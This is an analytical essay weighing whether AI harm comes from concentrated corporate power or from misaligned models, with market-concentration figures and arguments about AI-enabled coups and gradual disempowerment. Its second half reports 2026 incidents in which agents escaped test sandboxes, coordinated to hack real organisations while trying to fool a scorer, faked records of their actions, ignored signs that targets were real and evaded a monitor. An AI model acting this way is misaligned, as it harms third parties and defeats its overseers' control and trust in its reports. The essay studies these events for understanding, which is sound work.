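The open claim is hard to score because the institute gave no date. Neither did Baker, who warned in October 2026 that the economy was vulnerable to a collapse of the AI bubble. Early warnings can turn out to be right. Alan Greenspan, then head of the Federal Reserve, spoke of "irrational exuberance" in December 1996. The Nasdaq, a share index full of technology companies, kept rising until March 2000 and then lost more than three-quarters of its value. Anyone scoring his warning in 1998 would have marked it wrong. But a forecast with no deadline is not much use,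 and saying that it has not come true yet becomes a poor defence after enough years of growing revenue.

One better forecast is that annual spending on AI data centres will fall at least a third below its peak by the end of 2028. Someone who believes AI is a bubble close to bursting should give this a probability well above 50%. If they don't, they are making the weaker claim that prices are too high and may stay high for a long time.

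The damage from a crash could be wide because so much now depends on a few investors and companies. The San Francisco Fed's *Is Optimism for Artificial Intelligence Boosting Investment?* (2026) found that among public companies, growth in capital spending and research funding had come entirely from the largest firms that were positive about AI. Other investment was already weak, and Pantheon analysts quoted in *Without AI spending, U.S. corporate investment in equipment would be negative* (Edwards, 2026) called the underlying decline "worryingly broad-based". A crash would also hurt households by lowering the value of their shares. Econbrowser's *"Core GDP" and AI Related Imports and Investment Contribution to GDP* cites an estimate that rising wealth accounted for about half of the growth in consumer spending in 2025.

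The internet proved useful despite the crash of 2000, so an AI crash would not prove that AI is useless. It would count most against the AI Futures Project's dates, because companies with less money would buy fewer chips and run fewer experiments. Narayanan and Kapoor could take it as a sign that investors had expected benefits decades too early. It would also bear out a prediction by the AI Now Institute that has so far failed. But it would not settle who ends up with the power, since the largest cloud companies could buy the data centres of their bankrupt rivals.

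## Whether AI concentrates economic and political power

The companies that own most of the world's computing power kept their lead through the AI boom, but by late 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic had also become very large. The AI Now Institute was right that a few companies would dominate, though it underestimated the newer ones. Whether market power turns into political power is harder to measure. The most detailed arguments about this come from researchers in or near AI safety, some of whom share the fear of critics of concentrated power that AI will do exactly what a few people want.

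### How the advantage builds up

*Artificial Power* (Brennan, Kak and Myers West, 2025) describes several advantages that reinforce one another. One comes from the cost of computing, since training a model costs the same however many people use it afterwards. If a company spends $1 billion on training and has a billion users, it needs to recover $1 from each. A rival that spends the same but has ten million users needs $100 from each, and will have less to spend on its next model. Older platforms have a similar advantage in data, which they have gathered for decades and which their users keep supplying.

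Cloud companies can profit from their competitors in AI. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their computing power, so part of what they earn goes to cloud companies that sell rival models. These companies also control many of the ways to reach customers. A firm that already runs a business's email and documents can quickly add AI to them, and Brennan and colleagues report that cloud companies did this automatically and raised the price. When the US government asked a court to make Google sell its Chrome browser, OpenAI offered to buy it. Brennan and colleagues take the offer as a sign that even a famous start-up needs a large platform to reach the public.

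Governments can add to these advantages through tax exemptions for data centres, public contracts and lenient rules. By November 2025 the AI Now Institute was arguing in the press that the US government was already bailing out the industry with public funds and regulatory changes.

How much each advantage matters depends on the part of the industry. Chips and the cloud services that rent them out form the bottom layer. Developers use them to train models, which they or other companies turn into applications. Concentration can rise in one layer while it falls in another.

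### Chips and cloud

The usual measure of market concentration is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, or HHI. It adds up the squares of every firm's market share:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

where each *s* is a share in per cent. Squaring gives large firms extra weight. Ten equal firms produce an index of 1,000, and a single monopolist produces 10,000. American competition agencies generally consider a market moderately concentrated between 1,000 and 1,800 and highly concentrated above that, according to the US Department of Justice's *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index*.

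The most complete recent figures are for cloud services. *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026) reports estimates from Synergy Research Group, a market research firm, for the third quarters of 2025 and 2026.

| Company | Share in 2025 | Squared | Share in 2026 | Squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 29% | 841 | 26% | 676 |
| Microsoft | 20% | 400 | 19% | 361 |
| Google | 13% | 169 | 16% | 256 |
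| Oracle | 3% | 9 | 4% | 16 |
| Alibaba | 4% | 16 | 4% | 16 |
| Total | 69% | 1,435 | 69% | 1,325 |

The other companies Synergy lists, from SpaceX at 3% down to a dozen at about 1% each, bring the 2026 index to about 1,360, which makes the cloud market moderately concentrated. The index for the top five fell by 110 points in a year because Amazon and Microsoft lost customers to Google and Oracle, but the five together held 69% of the market in both years. The fall therefore gives no reassurance to a critic who worries about a handful of companies controlling the infrastructure.

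The combined share of the cloud market held by Amazon, Microsoft and Google has changed little since 2021. ITPro's *Amazon, Microsoft and Google lead the cloud market* gives them 33%, 20% and 10% respectively in the third quarter of 2021, or 63% in all. Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Share Trends* puts their combined share at 61% in 2023, 62% in 2024, 63% in 2025 and 61% in 2026. Over those five years, the market grew from $45 billion to $168 billion a quarter.

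Cloud services include a great deal besides AI, such as storage and ordinary websites. For AI chips in particular, concentration has risen. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone had around 25%, about three-quarters of it on chips of its own design, according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?* That is enough to work out a minimum for the index. The sum of squares is smallest when the other four companies divide the remaining 46% equally, which gives

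25² + 4 × 11.5² ≈ 1,150

and the true figure must be higher, because they don't.

These figures show who owns the chips, not who uses them. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* counts a rented chip as belonging to the cloud company rather than the developer renting it. OpenAI used only about 10–15% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Another Epoch AI estimate suggests that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the laboratories inside Google and Meta together probably still used less than half. Google and Meta use many of their other chips to choose advertisements and recommend content. A developer could therefore get several times more computing power without anyone building a new data centre, if it could pay more for existing chips than their owners earn by using them for advertising.

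### Developers and applications

Businesses spent $177 billion on AI in 2026, more than four times as much as a year earlier, according to Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026). Surveys differ on which developer leads, and the firms that run them often have a financial interest in the result. Menlo is an investor in Anthropic. Andreessen Horowitz, an investor in OpenAI, polled 100 executives of very large companies and found that OpenAI received about 56% of their spending on models. The Decoder reports that the executives expected OpenAI to have 53% in 2026, with Anthropic and Google at 18% each. But among American businesses that pay for their software through the finance company Ramp, Anthropic had overtaken OpenAI by May 2026, 41% to 39%, according to Begeek's *OpenAI revient sur Anthropic chez les professionnels* (2026).

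Either way, this layer is much more concentrated than the cloud. The executives' expected shares give an index of at least 53² + 18² + 18² = 3,457, nearly twice the level at which American agencies call a market highly concentrated. It is also much less settled. Begeek reports that customers change models readily when performance, prices or data rules change, and Anthropic could hardly have overtaken OpenAI if they didn't. A developer that can lose its lead within a year has less power over its customers than the index alone suggests. A critic could reply that two developers who rent from the same few clouds don't offer much of a choice, and that is true of the infrastructure.

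How concentrated the market for AI applications looks depends almost entirely on what one counts. ChatGPT had more than 81% of all sessions across six chatbots in September 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (2026). Three months earlier, Hale's *ChatGPT market share falls below 50% for first time* (2026) had reported that users were moving to Google's Gemini. A share of 81% adds more than 6,500 points to the index, compared with 2,500 for a share of 50%. Both reports could be right if one counts visits and the other counts people, since someone who opens ChatGPT twenty times a day and Gemini once is a user of both. A bet on chatbot concentration therefore has to specify the measure.

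AI products for businesses are more varied. At the end of 2025, Menlo Ventures counted at least ten with annual revenue above $1 billion and fifty above $100 million. Yet Microsoft dominated AI applications in the Andreessen Horowitz survey, as Brennan and colleagues would expect of a company whose software many businesses already use.

### Free models and copying

Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, are the main reason to doubt that a few developers can keep control of AI. By late 2026 the best of them were Chinese and trailed the leading closed models by some months. A lag that short limits what a developer can charge for anything except its newest model.

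A rival that stays the same number of months behind can still fall further behind in ability. A six-month lag meant a gap of about 7 points on Anthropic's capabilities index at the pace its models kept before October 2025, and means more than 14 at the later pace. If AI speeds up research further, rivals would have to improve faster just to keep the gap in ability from growing.

Developers who trail the leaders catch up partly through distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. This costs less than discovering how to produce those outputs. The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026) that in September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an industrial scale. In *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026), Reuters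 quotes one American official who says Washington considers distillation the main reason for the narrower gap between American and Chinese models, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers call it one factor among several. If the official is right, American companies could widen the gap by keeping their best models to themselves, since distillation requires access to a model's outputs.

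Downloading a model doesn't supply the chips to run it, so open-weight models spread the ability to use AI much more widely than the ability to build it or to run millions of copies. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, a share that had been falling. Alibaba, which releases open-weight models, is also the world's fifth-largest cloud provider.

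### Whether Big Tech stayed on top

In June 2025, Brennan and colleagues wrote that the leading AI companies (Microsoft, Google, Meta, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic) had barely changed in two years. Eighteen months later, these are still the main American companies, although SpaceX has bought xAI. The claim has held as a forecast that no outsider would join them.

It has been less accurate as a forecast that the older platforms would keep the newer companies subordinate. Rike and Buchanan (November 2026), in *AI to ROI News & Analysis*, valued Anthropic at $1.4 trillion in its coming share sale, about 23 times the figure in the institute's report. Anthropic has also entered Synergy's list of the ten largest cloud providers, and it planned to buy a large number of Google's chips instead of renting them. The older companies have prospered too. Google's cloud revenue doubled in a year, partly because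 developers such as Anthropic need so many chips.

The newer companies could still become dependent again because they need funding. OpenAI's revenue reached $10 billion in the third quarter, but its losses were enormous. Kharazian (2026) reports in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* that AI spending by Ramp's customers rose by only 1.65% in October. If that continued for a year, spending would grow by about 22%, far less than the fourfold rise that Menlo measured. With growth that slow, unprofitable developers would need funding from profitable companies, which are mostly the cloud owners.

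The institute's position is hard to test because the same report calls the industry's power "vastly inflated, contingent, and poised for disruption", so either a lasting hold or a sudden collapse would fit part of it. A testable version would be that in 2030 the same five companies will own at least 65% of AI computing power, and that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic will own most of the chips it uses. On the evidence so far, the first prediction looks likely to come true and the second could go either way.

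### Coups with fewer accomplices

A rich company can lobby, fund candidates and threaten to move its data centres elsewhere, but it can't make soldiers or judges obey it. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in "AI-Enabled Coups: How a Small Group Could Use AI to Seize Power" (2025) that AI could remove this limit. Davidson, who works on the speed of AI progress at the research group Forethought, discusses the paper in AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025).

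Their argument starts from the fact that people who seize power have always needed a lot of help. Soldiers can refuse to fire, and officials can resign or warn the newspapers. Suppose a plot needs 500 people and each has a 1% chance of exposing it. The chance that it stays secret is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, which is less than 1%. If AI does most of the work and the plot needs only 20 people, the chance is 82%. (Real conspirators don't decide independently, but the direction is right.)

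The paper identifies three ways in which AI could make a coup easier. A head of government or a chief executive could replace staff with AI systems openly loyal to him alone. Someone at an AI developer could train a model to be secretly loyal to him, and that loyalty could pass to later models if the first one helps build them. Or a company well ahead of its rivals could have sole use of AI that is superb at hacking, strategy or weapons design before anyone else has a defence. To prevent this, Davidson and his co-authors want AI systems that refuse to help with illegal seizures of power, independent checks for hidden loyalties, and shared access to the most capable systems.

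One objection is that software can't arrest a president, so coup plotters will need armed people until there are capable robots. But they don't need to command the whole army if the rest of it expects them to win and stays in barracks. An elected leader could also avoid the need for force by using AI to replace the officials who would block an illegal order.

Rival AI systems are a better reason for doubt. If competitors are only a few months behind, a plotter's advantage should last only a few months. But a short lead matters more if AI research speeds up. If research went ten times as fast, a three-month lead would be worth what a thirty-month lead is worth today. The danger of a coup by a single company therefore depends heavily on whether research speeds up as much as the AI Futures Project forecasts, and people who expect only a moderate speedup should worry about it less. The danger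 of a coup by a government depends less on the speedup, because a government already has an army and can forbid its domestic rivals to compete.

### Losing power without a plot

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a loss of control that could happen without a coup or an AI rebellion. Krueger, the Montreal researcher who wants moratoriums, is a co-author.

They argue that economies and governments serve ordinary people partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, but mostly because these institutions can't work without people. A customer can buy a cup of coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas want wages, and she has the money because somebody needs her work too. Governments that depend on taxes from people's work have a reason to keep those people healthy, educated and reasonably content.

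If AI does the work more cheaply, most people lose their wages and, with them, their influence as consumers. A government funded by taxes on AI profits no longer needs its citizens' labour and has less reason to represent them. Competition drives the process, because a company that insists on human approval for every decision loses business to one that doesn't. Young people also stop learning skills that they expect AI to take over, which makes the AI more necessary. Laws on wages and working hours add to the cost of employing people but not to the cost of running AI. Voters could try to stop this, but by then the companies that benefit would have more money to influence the vote.

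Kulveit and colleagues accept that AI might concentrate power in a small group of humans, but they think people could also hand much of it over to AI systems. The systems' owners may find that decisions have become too fast and complex to oversee, and that anyone who slows down to check them loses money. In the milder outcome, people live comfortably while a growing part of the economy has nothing to do with what they want. In the worse one, AI-run businesses bid up the price of land and energy until people can't afford necessities. The AI Now Institute, by contrast, expects the owners to remain in charge.

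People could live from capital or public payments instead of wages, as pensioners do, and pensioners have plenty of political influence. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, despite having an income that doesn't depend on its citizens' labour. These examples show that people don't inevitably lose political power when their income, or their government's, stops depending on their work. But pensioners live in countries that still need workers, and Norway still needs Norwegians to run its police, courts and army, so neither example shows what would happen if a government needed hardly anyone, which no country has yet tested.

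Another objection is that AI which truly served its users would warn them and help them resist. It might, but an AI system that serves a company well will also help it compete, even if its managers would prefer everyone to slow down. Better advice doesn't remove each company's good reasons to keep competing, but it could make an agreement to stop easier to negotiate. Kulveit and colleagues have no concrete plan that they expect to work without such an agreement.

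*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises the premise in such scenarios that technical progress continues without interruption while people gradually lose power. This premise needs defending, because making advanced chips takes stable trade, reliable electricity and thousands of specialists, and a society in which most people are losing their incomes may supply none of these. Unrest could slow AI down before the loss of power became permanent, but it might also lead governments to rely on AI for policing, which would speed up that loss.

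In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh widens the argument beyond the economy. She distinguishes decisive risk, in which one event such as a takeover ends or ruins humanity's future, from accumulative risk, in which smaller harms build up until they pass a critical threshold. These smaller harms, usually called ethical or social, include manipulation, surveillance and economic disruption. Critics of concentrated AI power have documented them for years, so if Kasirzadeh is right, some people who dismiss existential risk have already been studying it.

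Harms accumulate only if they arrive faster than a society repairs them. Suppose AI does 2 units of damage a year and institutions repair 20% of existing damage each year. Damage then settles at 2 / 0.2 = 10 units. If the repair rate then falls to 5% because courts and newspapers have weakened, damage climbs towards 40. A society that collapses at 25 would do so in the fourteenth year after the repair rate fell, even though the yearly harm never increased.

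Nobody knows where the threshold is, which weakens the argument because almost any bad news can count as a step towards it. Under the model, growing delays in putting things right would be better evidence for Kasirzadeh's view, even in years without a scandal. A rising number of AI scandals would be poor evidence if courts, regulators and the press were dealing with each one as quickly as before.

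### Obedience and control

Two questions separate most of these fears: whether capable AI does what its owners want, and whether few or many people control it.

| | Few people control the most capable AI | Many people and institutions control it |
|---|---|---|
| **AI obeys its owners** | Rule by a company, a government or a clique, as in the coup argument | An ordinary technology with ordinary misuse, though gradual disempowerment can begin here |
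| **AI does not obey its owners** | One project loses control of its own system, as in the darker ending of AI 2027 | Many systems escape control at different times, and nobody can switch them all off |

Misalignment researchers worry most about the bottom row, regardless of column, while critics of concentrated power doubt that it will lead to catastrophe. Hardly anyone in either group objects to the outcome in the top right-hand corner, although Kulveit and colleagues doubt that people could maintain it.

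The two sides disagree most about obedient AI controlled by a small group. The AI Now Institute expects this outcome, considers it a disaster, and thinks it has already begun. Many misalignment researchers consider it bad but preferable to losing control of AI altogether. AI 2027 depicts this outcome in its more hopeful ending, and the 2023 forecasting study excluded survivable tyrannies from its definition of catastrophe. Davidson is an exception, as are the readers of his paper who now rank a human takeover close to an AI takeover.

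This ranking depends on both probabilities and values. Suppose someone gives a 20% chance to a lasting tyranny run with obedient AI and a 10% chance to extinction caused by disobedient AI. The tyranny is then the larger expected harm if it is more than half as bad as extinction. People who think tyranny is much less bad can point out that extinction is permanent, while tyrants die, quarrel with their allies and sometimes lose their nerve. But past tyrannies ended partly because rulers needed other people, who eventually stopped cooperating. If AI removes that need, past tyrannies are a poor guide to how long such a regime would last.

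The table also shows why each group can see the other's remedy as dangerous. Better alignment methods move the world from the bottom row to the top, but if few people control AI at the time, a critic of concentrated power will say that researchers have only given an oligarchy more reliable tools. Breaking up the leading companies moves the world from the left column to the right, and a misalignment researcher may answer that having more developers creates more chances for a fatal mistake. If each developer independently has a 5% chance of losing control of a dangerous system, the chance that at least one does is 14% with three developers and 64% with twenty.

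That calculation assumes that having more developers would not improve safety, which may be wrong. Competitors can expose each other's mistakes, and if a system escaped from one of twenty companies, the other nineteen could help contain it. But the 5% might rise if twenty companies were racing. The answer depends on whether one escaped system would be enough to cause a catastrophe, which the two sides disagree about.

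Davidson and his co-authors want coup-proof AI systems that would refuse an illegal order even from the company that built them. To critics of concentrated power, this is a safeguard against the systems' owners. Misalignment researchers might welcome it too, but they would want to know what else the systems might refuse, since a model that judges which orders are legitimate could also reject attempts to correct it. Both groups could probably accept a narrow compromise in which the AI refuses illegal orders but never resists being switched off or retrained.

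Someone who tries to seize power with AI could also make it more likely that a misaligned AI takes control. Plotters can't let many people check their systems without risking exposure, so they would have to trust the AI more than an ordinary company does. If the AI were misaligned, they would have excluded the people best placed to notice. In that case, preventing coups reduces both dangers, which gives critics of concentrated power and researchers who fear misalignment a practical reason to work together even if they disagree with each other's forecasts.

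### Observations that would separate the cells

Market shares can help distinguish the left column from the right, but they are nearly useless for distinguishing the top row from the bottom. Other observations would work better for the rows.

| Observation | What it would make more likely |
|---|---|
| The best model inside the leading company is further ahead of anything outsiders can use each year | Control by few |
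| Developers without their own cloud business train competitive models on chips they own | Control by many |
| A leader uses AI to carry out an order that staff had refused | Obedient AI in few hands |
| Company leaders try to stop or correct their own system and repeatedly fail | Disobedient AI |
| Managers and officials want to take decisions back from AI but can't afford to | Gradual disempowerment |

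The gap in ability between internal and public models is the most useful of these for the next few years, because it is relevant to both coups and competition. Outsiders can't see it today unless a company tells them. If companies had to report the abilities of unreleased models to an independent body, that body could measure the gap without publishing anything rivals could copy.

Auditors are unlikely to find a secret loyalty in a leading AI model, but finding one would be strong evidence that developers' insiders are a serious threat. Suppose the chance of finding one by 2030 is 10% if insiders are a serious threat and 1% if they are not, since auditors could raise a false alarm or find the work of one person acting alone. Finding one would then give a likelihood ratio of 10 in favour of the threat. Finding none would give a ratio of 0.9 / 0.99, or about 0.91, which is only weak evidence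 against it. That evidence would be stronger if auditors had first shown that they could detect loyalties planted as a test.

Several companies disclosed in 2026 that their models had broken into outside systems, so failures of obedience are already on record. Where such a case belongs in the table depends on whether the people in charge could stop the behaviour once they knew about it. A system that breaks a rule but stops when corrected is much closer to the top row than one that works around the correction.

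Gradual disempowerment is the hardest to observe, because every system involved may be following its instructions. A better sign than dependence would be a hospital whose managers dislike how an AI system allocates treatment and have the legal right to change it, but leave it alone because no one on the staff can do the job any more and the hospital would lose its funding while they learned. Dependence alone doesn't establish disempowerment, since hospitals also depend on electricity without losing control over medical decisions.

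## Whether harm comes from model behaviour or company conduct

Between July and September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google confirmed that their models had broken into real organisations' computer systems during tests. Critics of concentrated power blamed careless companies, and researchers who fear misaligned AI blamed the models' behaviour. The investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic support both explanations, and neither cause would have led to the harm alone. The companies ran dangerous tests with too few precautions, and most of the models kept attacking despite good evidence that their targets were real.

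The two groups' forecasts differ more clearly than their explanations. Critics of concentrated AI power expect most serious harm to come from negligence and from deliberate uses of AI in surveillance, workplaces, policing and war. Researchers who fear misaligned AI expect a growing share to come from AI systems doing things nobody asked for, even at companies that take ordinary precautions.

### The 2026 intrusions

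In July, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit security flaws. It ran them as tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep these off the internet and apart from one another. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents got round both restrictions and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. They ran their own code on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also broke into OpenAI's internal systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets.

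The agents were trying to cheat on the test. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 of them had used an improvised message board and that about 700 of those joined the attack. Many had tasks that nobody could solve in the intended way. They hoped to learn how the test's automated scorer worked so they could fool it, but they had misunderstood the scorer. Most already had the answers they needed, and the break-in did not raise their scores.

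OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the first three incidents Anthropic found, and it later found a fourth. Anthropic had told each model that it had no internet access, but a set-up mistake had left the connection open. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target. Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. An unreleased research model broke into unrelated systems, then recognised that one belonged to a real company and stopped. In the fourth incident, an early version of Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it failed to find a way to abandon its task.

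CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) reported a similar case in August. In September, The Indian Express published *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026).

### Careless companies

OpenAI's own timeline supports the AI Now Institute's complaint about neglected security. In late May, an OpenAI team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm. Staff traced the activity to the test but advised that there was no need to stop it, according to OpenAI's technical report. A week later the agents overloaded an internal service until it crashed. OpenAI repaired the service and resumed testing on 7 July, before the leaders handling the incident understood that the agents were communicating. Four days later the agents were inside Hugging Face's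 systems.

OpenAI also had software that reads a model's written reasoning and flags dangerous plans, but did not run it on these tests. The company estimates that the current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026) cites a New York Times report that fits how critics of corporate power expect accidents to happen. According to the report, some employees had warned managers months earlier about poor monitoring of new models during tests, and were told that testing had to move quickly to meet the release schedule.

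Anthropic made simpler mistakes. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) admits that the company had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. Its prompts did not tell the models which systems were off limits. Anthropic did not discover the earliest incident, which happened in January, until August. McKerchar's *When AI doesn’t know the target is real*, a post for the security company Sophos, argues that the OpenAI case was mostly about containment and that three decades of security basics still decide the outcome. Sophos has a commercial interest in this argument, but Anthropic's account supports it. Barrett (2026), in *Making Sense of AI Dread?*, points out that the companies could impose stricter testing standards on themselves without waiting for governments.

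### Models that explained away the evidence

In July, Anthropic called its incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models seemed to believe they were in a simulation. It retracted this in September, after concluding that its models interpreted evidence in ways that let them carry on and were willing to do harm to complete a narrow task.

The best evidence comes from experiments on Mythos 5. Anthropic showed separate copies of the model the results it had seen during the incident, one at a time and without the context. The copies judged 79% of these results to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model clearly recognised such signs in only about 1% of its steps.

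Anthropic then reran Mythos 5 many times from the point where it was about to decide to publish the malicious software, adding stronger signs that the internet was real. The share of reruns in which Mythos 5 said the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside the test stayed at about 45%. If a false belief had caused the attack, correcting the belief should have made the attack less common. But when Mythos 5 was told outright that the system was live on the public internet, it gave up that route every time.

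These reruns started partway through a run that had already gone wrong, and Anthropic relied heavily on AI to grade the results. It was also investigating itself, although it has agreed to give METR wide access for an independent inquiry. Still, an operational failure would have been easier to admit, so the change of mind deserves some weight.

The behaviour of OpenAI's agents cannot be excused as taking place in a simulation. Wijk and colleagues found that agents joined the attack because they thought it would help other agents cheat, even though they recognised it as unethical and outside their task. One hesitated until another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, which it treated as authorisation. Others refused. About 7% of the transcripts contained faked records of what an agent had done. The fakes that the investigators found were small tests of a way to fool the scorer, and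 the agents' written reasoning showed no intent to deceive people.

That investigation had limits too. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI, which agreed the questions with them in advance and could redact what they wrote. There was far too much material for three people, so they gave much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack.

### How training produced the behaviour

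Reinforcement learning rewards a model for succeeding at practice tasks, so a flawed task can teach it to cheat. To test the extent of this effect, Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 real tasks that the company had found to be flawed. In simulations, the model broke out of its test environment and attacked other organisations' systems. It would also tamper with its own reward and give advice on bioweapons to satisfy a grader. The same model without this training misbehaved less.

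By spring 2026, Anthropic had been producing practice tasks faster than it could check them. In April it froze changes for about a month and flagged more than 10% of its tasks for problems. Some flawed tasks still stayed in use, partly because human reviewers dismissed correct warnings as false alarms. OpenAI found a similar problem in a training run for the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack. The training rewarded elaborate cheating, which became more common during the run.

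A critic can call this negligence at an earlier stage, since nobody forced the companies to train models on tasks they hadn't checked. A misalignment researcher can answer that this is what misalignment means, because the developers produced a disposition they did not intend and a month of dedicated work did not remove it. Both descriptions are accurate, and they lead to different forecasts only if checking can't keep up as training grows. Anthropic's experience in the spring suggests that keeping up is hard, but the company had been expanding its training as fast as possible and could have chosen to go more slowly.

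### Would ordinary precautions have been enough?

It makes no sense to call the company 60% responsible for an intrusion and the model 40%, because a change in either could have prevented nearly all the damage. A properly sealed environment keeps even a reckless model from doing harm outside it, and a model that stops at the first sign of a real target does little harm even when someone has left the connection open. It is more useful to compare how easily people can fix each cause and how reliably each fix will last.

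Ordinary engineering would have been enough in Anthropic's four cases, as the company itself says. Some of the remedies took very little effort. When Anthropic reran the research model's incident and told the model it could end a broken task without penalty, it ended the task every time within four turns of losing its original target. Reminding Mythos 5 which systems were in scope made it stop at once in 90% of reruns. When the reminder came three turns earlier, the model stopped in only 40%, so instructions given at the start of a long task may not be enough.

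The OpenAI case is harder to judge. The company had tested its sandbox, the isolated environment in which the agents ran, but the agents escaped by exploiting previously unknown flaws. Ordinary engineering can't eliminate every unknown flaw, but it does include checking that a test's tasks can be solved and stopping the test when an alarm goes off, which would have prevented the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the attack. The company later found that the instructions and software surrounding the public version of ChatGPT could make its models over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure in the same kind of test.

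All of this favours the critics, but the same behaviour also occurred in a test without the accident. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, gave Mythos 5 a similar challenge and deliberately allowed it to use the internet. In nine of 43 runs (21%), the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations, as Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes.

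A critic could reply that it was careless to give internet access to a model that was trained to hack and lacked its usual safeguards. The institute seems to agree, since it no longer allows internet access by default. But removing access only works for tests, because customers want agents that can use the internet. For those agents, the developer has to rely on the model to decline dangerous actions and on software to block them. Anthropic found that the cybersecurity filters on its public model would have blocked its three main incidents. But one of its newer monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated.

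The British result also shows that a low overall rate can mislead. Anthropic's first search found six harmful runs among 141,006, or one in about 23,500, while the British rate was about one in five. The two searches counted different things, and many of the runs in Anthropic's search involved other models or never reached a real target. The lower figure fairly measures how often things went wrong, but it is little help in predicting what Mythos 5 does when it has an opportunity to cause harm.

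### Whether it keeps happening

Intrusions at four companies in one year are hard to blame on one firm's bad habits. But they are not independent evidence. Irregular, the outside firm that built Anthropic's tests, also tested OpenAI's models, and OpenAI reports that a misconfiguration at Irregular let its models onto the internet too. Anthropic and OpenAI both switched off safeguards for these tests to measure what the models could do. If every developer copies the same risky practice, they will all have the same accident, whether the underlying problem is the practice or the models.

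The cases cluster in summer 2026 partly because people started looking for them. Anthropic searched its records only after OpenAI's announcement, and one of the incidents it found was already seven months old. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. That is reassuring about Anthropic's past tests, but the search relied on automated scans, and an earlier scan had missed the fourth incident.

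Later incidents are better evidence, because the companies had been warned. Görgen, who criticises the voluntary pledges that the companies then signed at the White House, lists several more intrusions by OpenAI's agents. In June, agents got into the portal of Medicare, Australia's public health system. Agents also accessed websites of the US Department of Commerce and of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets. Transluce, an independent laboratory, found the American cases, which OpenAI had not noticed. These intrusions all happened before OpenAI tightened its controls, but another took place on 20 September, weeks after it had announced new safeguards.

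The September intrusion is some evidence for the misalignment researchers' view. Suppose the chance of another intrusion so soon was 60% if training is the main problem and 30% if carelessness is. The likelihood ratio is then 2, so someone who started at even odds would become about 67% confident in the training explanation. The intrusion shouldn't move anyone much further, because OpenAI was still extending its new controls to all its research in late August. Repeated intrusions at a company that had finished extending its controls would be much harder to blame on missing precautions.

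### Lower rates and limited capability

Anthropic has measured how often its models go outside a deliberately weakened sandbox to use credentials or files they shouldn't. Mythos 5 did so in 39% of scenarios. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports rates of 3.3% for Opus 5.5, released in September, and 3.1% for Mythos 5.2, released in November. *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) also reports that the new model finds more security flaws while escaping less often. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 was willing to take severely harmful actions about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two models released soon after it.

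These results count against the simplest misalignment forecast, that more capable models misbehave more often. Anthropic made its models more capable and cut the rate of misbehaviour by more than 90% within months. It thinks better training tasks caused much of the drop, which supports the critics' view that companies can fix the problem when they try. The difference between 3.3% and 3.1% is too small to show any further improvement.

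A lower rate doesn't guarantee fewer incidents, because people keep giving agents more to do. Suppose the use of agents grows fourfold in a year, as business spending on AI did. If the rate fell from 39% to 3.1% over that year, incidents would still fall by about two-thirds. But if the rate then stayed at 3.1% through another year of the same growth, there would be about 27% more incidents than at the start. Each incident might also do more damage, since a more capable model can break into better-defended systems.

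All such figures are weaker evidence because models can suspect that they are being tested, as Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) acknowledges. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, an early version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment test.

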